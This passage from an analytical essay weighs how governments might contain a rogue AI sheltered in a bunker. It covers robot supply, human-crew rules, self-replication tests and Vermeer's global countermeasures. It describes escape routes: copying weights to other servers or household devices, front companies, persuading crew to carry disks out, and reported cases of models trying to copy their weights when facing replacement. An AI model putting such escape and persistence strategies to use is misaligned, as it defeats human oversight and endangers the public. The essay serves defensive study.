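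This advantage may not last long. Epoch AI thinks that if robots suddenly became useful enough to set off a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even at the lower range, they would make 20,000 robots in two to five days. Reducers would also be a poor part to rely on for leverage, because they need far less precision than chips and no clean rooms, so a good workshop might learn to make them. Chips and motor controllers are much harder to make, but they are small enough to hide.

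New factories are easier to notice. Epoch AI estimates that the fastest construction takes six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take less than a year. People would therefore have some warning before a robot factory next to a bunker made anything. The warning would be weaker if the AI needed only a few hundred robots, which it could order from an ordinary supplier.

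People might also see all this without becoming suspicious. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky expects that, by default, people will do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. The robots would have a human owner and a good commercial reason to exist. Companies would object to having to report every large purchase of motors because the reports would reveal their plans, and almost all the reported orders would be innocent.

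Stockpiles at military sites are even harder to interpret. A bunker is meant to hold unusually large stocks of fuel and spare parts, and the army that owns it will keep the amounts secret. The clearest sign would be stores that didn't match the site's purpose, such as thousands of motor controllers at a data centre with 40 staff and no robots. Only somebody with access to both the storeroom and the official plan would notice. That could be an auditor from another part of the same government, whom generals would accept more readily than a foreign inspector.

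### Keeping some jobs human

The last approach is to deliberately slow the replacement of people. The reader of Understanding AI who proposed banning dexterous robots admitted that the ban would have a huge economic cost, but thought the benefits might be worth it. Another reader preferred to work on making AI share human goals, but accepted that this might fail.

Cotra doubts that regulation could stretch the gap between ability and deployment beyond the couple of years she already allows for. Her reasons are that the AI industry isn't highly regulated, its firms adopt new technology eagerly, and they could buy a supplier that refused to automate or do its work themselves. The AI in the worked example needed 14 months, so even a two-year delay could decide a particular siege, but only if the AI went rogue during those two years.

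The military objection is harder to answer. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in rapidly automating industry, and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that banned dexterous robots would be betting that no rival would pull ahead in this way. The reader who proposed the ban expected rogue states to build such robots for their armies, and thought that bigger, clumsier machines, which would still be legal, could destroy them. That might work in the first year. But if one country's robots doubled every year while another's industry grew by 20 percent a year, after five years the robots would have multiplied 32 times and the industry 2.5 times. Ajeya Cotra has described how such a contest might leave every country wholly reliant on an automated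 military, with AI systems able to take over the world easily if they wanted to.

A narrower rule would avoid most of the economic cost. Governments could require people to do a few essential jobs at hardened data centres, such as opening the main fuel valve and servicing the switchgear, and ban robots from those sites. This would cost a few dozen salaries per site, and the rest of the economy could still automate. The evidence would also be much easier to interpret, because a single robot on site would break the rule and nobody would have to judge whether an order was unusual. After a cutoff, a blockade would keep new robots out.

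Armies would dislike a rule requiring human crews, because a bunker with a human crew would probably fail sooner under an ordinary enemy's siege than one full of robots. A state would be accepting a known weakness to guard against a danger it might not believe in. It would be more likely to agree if its rivals did the same, but checking would mean letting foreign inspectors into each country's most secret buildings. A government might adopt the rule for its own sites in peacetime, as a safeguard against losing control of them, but in a war it would be under heavy pressure to bring in robots.

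## Spreading copies instead of sheltering

The fifth premise, that the AI has nowhere else to go, fails if working copies are running on other machines, because a blockade can stop only the computers behind it. An AI might do without a bunker and rely on copies alone. It would have no walls or stores of its own, but people would have to find the copies before they could act against them.

### Why nobody can starve the copies alone

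A sheltered AI is in a fixed place, so once governments have identified the site, they know which roads, pipes and cables to close, and the stores inside can only shrink. Copies on ordinary servers have no stores and depend on other people's electricity and on other people's technicians to replace parts, so they need human maintainers even more than a sheltered AI does. Their breakdown time might be a few days, which is how long a data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for, and their replacement time could be decades.

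In theory that is a very strong lever, but it would be hard to use because the same power stations and technicians keep hospitals, water pumps and phone networks going. Most of the workers wouldn't know they were also serving an AI. To shut down copies in unknown places, governments would have to cut the electricity everywhere a copy might be, and keep it off for longer than the backup generators could run. People without running water or refrigeration probably wouldn't put up with that for a week.

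A blackout also wouldn't delete the AI, because a model is a set of files, mostly the numbers called weights that training produces, and files survive on a disk without power. After a successful siege, soldiers could enter the bunker and take the disks, but after a worldwide blackout, any copies nobody had found could start running again once the power returned.

Many AI systems are spread out before anything goes wrong. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to any servers it could reach. If a state put a commercial model in its bunker, other copies would probably be serving customers around the world. Those copies might be well behaved, and the developer could normally switch them off. But nobody can switch off every copy of an open model, because anyone can download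 its weights.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

The UK's AI Security Institute has built a set of tests called *RepliBench* to measure how close AI systems are to spreading without help. The tests cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running for a long time. The first five models tested succeeded at many of the individual tasks, but none posed a credible threat of spreading on their own. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial firms require and to set up copies that would last.

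Scores then rose quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 tests, and by the summer of 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time. The institute adds that models are still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because the tests are simplified and a real attempt would have to get through several steps without anybody noticing. If there were four steps and a model had a 60 percent chance at each, it would get through all of them only 0.6^4, or about 13 percent, of the time. The models did worst on the last steps, setting up a copy and keeping it going, which matter most to an AI that needs somewhere else to run.

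In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), working with Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence by having models break into a test server and set up a working AI on it. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 percent. But the researchers had given each server a simple flaw and no defences. The Claude models also had no access to their own weights, so they installed a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen.

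The Qwen models did copy themselves. The most successful version, which needs only one data-centre chip, did so in 33 percent of runs. In one trial, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a rented machine in Canada and left it alone. Within two hours and 41 minutes, there were working copies in the United States, Finland and India, each set up by the one before. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* relays the team's view that such an agent would be a jurisdictional nightmare to shut down, since no single government could order all the machines off.

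The chains of copies often broke, though. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of runs from the original machine. The rate fell to 9 percent for runs from the machines it had taken over, and to 6 percent one step further on. With one attempt at each step, the chance of completing all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. An AI that could try again after each failure would do much better, but every attempt would give people another chance to notice it.

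Copies may not need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic on the sort of chips found in smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters (weights) ran on eight of the nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps in copying themselves, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, completed all the steps in order in simplified tests, which left out some security steps according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

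IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier that a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as finding "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but said nobody knows how likely it is. The forecast for the end of the year is the weakest part of Anthropic's case, because it assumes that a past trend will continue and that success in a simplified test will carry over to real networks.

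All these tests measure what a model can do when told to. The AI Security Institute has seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after researchers told them they would be replaced. A September 2025 study, described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argued that a system's goals, its access to tools and its ability to persist matter far more than whether it can start another copy. A rogue AI that wants to avoid a siege already has the goal, and the evidence leaves its ability to persist most in doubt.

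### What holds copies back

An AI's size limits where it can hide. The larger Qwen model has 122 billion parameters and ran on two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At that ratio, a model ten times as large would need about 20 such chips. The chips would have to be close together and linked by very fast connections, because they exchange partial results for every word the model produces. Few owners have 20 of these chips to spare, and those who do would probably notice if someone else's work was keeping the chips busy.

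Large models also take longer to move. At one byte per parameter, the model with ten times as many parameters would be about 1.2 terabytes and take around 27 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. A model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen version that copied itself most often, would take 36 minutes.

A small model could hide on a household device, but it would have very little computing power. Karnofsky's simplified example gives each copy of a human-level AI 10^14 calculations per second. If a cheap television box can do 10^11, which is probably generous, one copy would need a thousand boxes, and home internet connections are too slow for them to share the work efficiently. So an AI that spread this way would either be much less capable than one in a bunker or run extremely slowly. That could change, since small models keep getting better.

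Infected devices can use the computing power of better machines. Researchers who write on the cleverhans blog built an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, in which weak machines sent their queries to captured machines with AI chips. This lets an AI spread to devices that can't run it. But it also brings back some of the weakness of having a headquarters, because cleaning the few machines with AI chips would leave all the others without the AI's reasoning.

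Whether owners can stop the spread by cleaning their machines one at a time depends on how fast the copies multiply. Zhou and Freeman expect copies on household devices to double in number over a period of days. If they doubled every three days, one copy could become about 400,000 in the eight weeks that OpenAI needed to find the Medicare breach in its own records, provided that many vulnerable devices were within reach. To make the number of copies fall, people would have to clean more than a fifth of the infected devices every day, and hardly anybody checks a device like an oven for infection. If the copies took a month to double, as large ones that need scarce chips well might, cleaning 2.3 percent a day would be enough.

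An AI could also rent computers honestly, but it would need money and often proof of identity. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that finding and paying for servers that stay available is still a serious obstacle. Engineers have so far contained the incidents that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by switching the models off. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside firms' existing systems for running powerful models. A copy in an AI company's own data centre would have plenty of suitable chips and no bill to pay, but people could search the data centre if they thought to look there.

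### Three worldwide options

Copies might spread anyway, as the AI agents did in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways of trying to stop a rogue AI worldwide. Vermeer assumes the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens either the survival of the American government or human well-being on a huge scale. He considers only options that might have global reach and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

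The most violent option is to set off nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The blast produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and circuits on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. A single warhead would affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres would get a pulse above 75 percent of the peak. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States at that strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between blasts, and nobody knows how long.

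Even then, the computers might survive. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the strength of a pulse's field tenfold, and large data centres may be at least as well shielded, though nobody can be sure without setting off a real pulse. A mountain vault would presumably protect its computers better still, so an AI with both a bunker and scattered copies might suffer less damage than its opponents.

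The pulse might wreck electricity grids, which hospitals, water supplies and communications depend on. It would also look to other nuclear powers like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might retaliate. Vermeer argues that the pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's ability to threaten people more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have crippled their own power, phones and computers for little gain.

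Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. One way is for the largest network companies to stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. The American government would need control over nearly all of these companies at once, and many are foreign. Another way is to shut down the central directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. This looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the directory's main servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could probably save the addresses it needed and skip the directory.

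Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for the AI to get around, but also much harder for people to do. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. It would also disrupt banks, traffic systems, emergency services and factories. The copies would keep running on the machines they already occupied, and people would have to find them without the internet to coordinate the search.

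Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with specialised AI. Digital vermin, as he calls them, would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI wanted, while hunter/killer AI would find and delete its copies. He thinks these have a better chance than the other options, but nobody has built them, and a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape control. A hunter's main advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI had to move from device to device to find computing power. It wouldn't have that advantage over an AI that already had 10,000 chips inside a mountain.

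Vermeer suggests layering the options, starting with specialised AI and using the nuclear pulse only as a last resort, but warns that even this might not be enough. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one must be the priority.

Vermeer deliberately left out cutting power to data centres because he was looking for global measures, but he says local ones are probably critical to any overall strategy. Where authorities know the specific targets, he thinks cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI whose copies could be anywhere. If each copy needed 20 linked chips, there would be far fewer places to hide, and with a list of the sites that have that hardware, governments could deal with each one locally.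 As Vermeer's advice about planning implies, they would have to draw up the list in advance and agree who would switch off which site. They would also have to accept losing whatever else those sites were running.

### A sheltered core with copies outside

An AI could combine the two approaches by keeping most of its computing power in a bunker and some copies elsewhere, or by holding several headquarters, as Karnofsky suggests. Suppose it has 10,000 chips inside the bunker and can use 100 outside. Cutting the bunker's communications would separate 99 percent of its computing power from the rest of the world on the first day, even if the generators had fuel for another year. The copies outside would have to run on the remaining 1 percent, perhaps as smaller, less capable models.

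Copies outside could still make the siege harder to maintain. They could order parts through front companies, try to win over a wavering government or attack the networks of the countries enforcing the blockade. They could do some of this without further contact with the core, by following plans it had sent them beforehand.

The copies could also grow. Going from 100 chips to 10,000 takes about 6.6 doublings, so if they doubled once a month, they would match the core's computing power in under seven months. The AI in the bunker might last for years if it kept a few mechanics and switched off most of its computers, so the copies could outgrow it while soldiers were still guarding the gate. Cutting off the core would give people a few months while the copies were weak. It would help a lot if people used that time to clean machines and secure data centres, but they would probably lose if they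 relied on the siege alone.

Copies also change the bargaining, because an AI that counts a copy as itself has some chance of surviving even when its sheltered core is certain to fail. If it put that chance at 40 percent, it would attack only if it thought an attack gave it better odds. A besieged AI with copies outside therefore has less reason to do something desperate. It also has less reason to disarm or let inspectors in, because the siege threatens only part of it. But copies that could cause harm outside the shelter would make an attack more likely to succeed, which might cancel out the AI's reduced incentive to attack.

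If the AI agreed to shut down its core, governments would want to know where the copies were. The AI could give them a list, but they would have no way of telling whether the list was complete.

It would be much easier to stop copies from leaving in the first place. A military bunker can have very few lines to the outside, and its owner could limit how much data they carry. At one megabit per second, a 1.2-terabyte model would take about 111 days to get out, long enough for somebody to notice the constant traffic and look into it. The limit wouldn't stop a model with 9 billion parameters, which could get out in 20 hours, and it would be useless if the AI came from somewhere else and left copies behind.

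It also would not stop someone from carrying out a copy on a disk. A drive big enough for the larger model fits in a pocket, and the AI might persuade a crew member to carry one, or hide its files on equipment the crew would take home anyway. A walkout meant to stop the AI could therefore spread it. Governments that promised the crew safe passage would need to search them as they left and keep every device they brought out.
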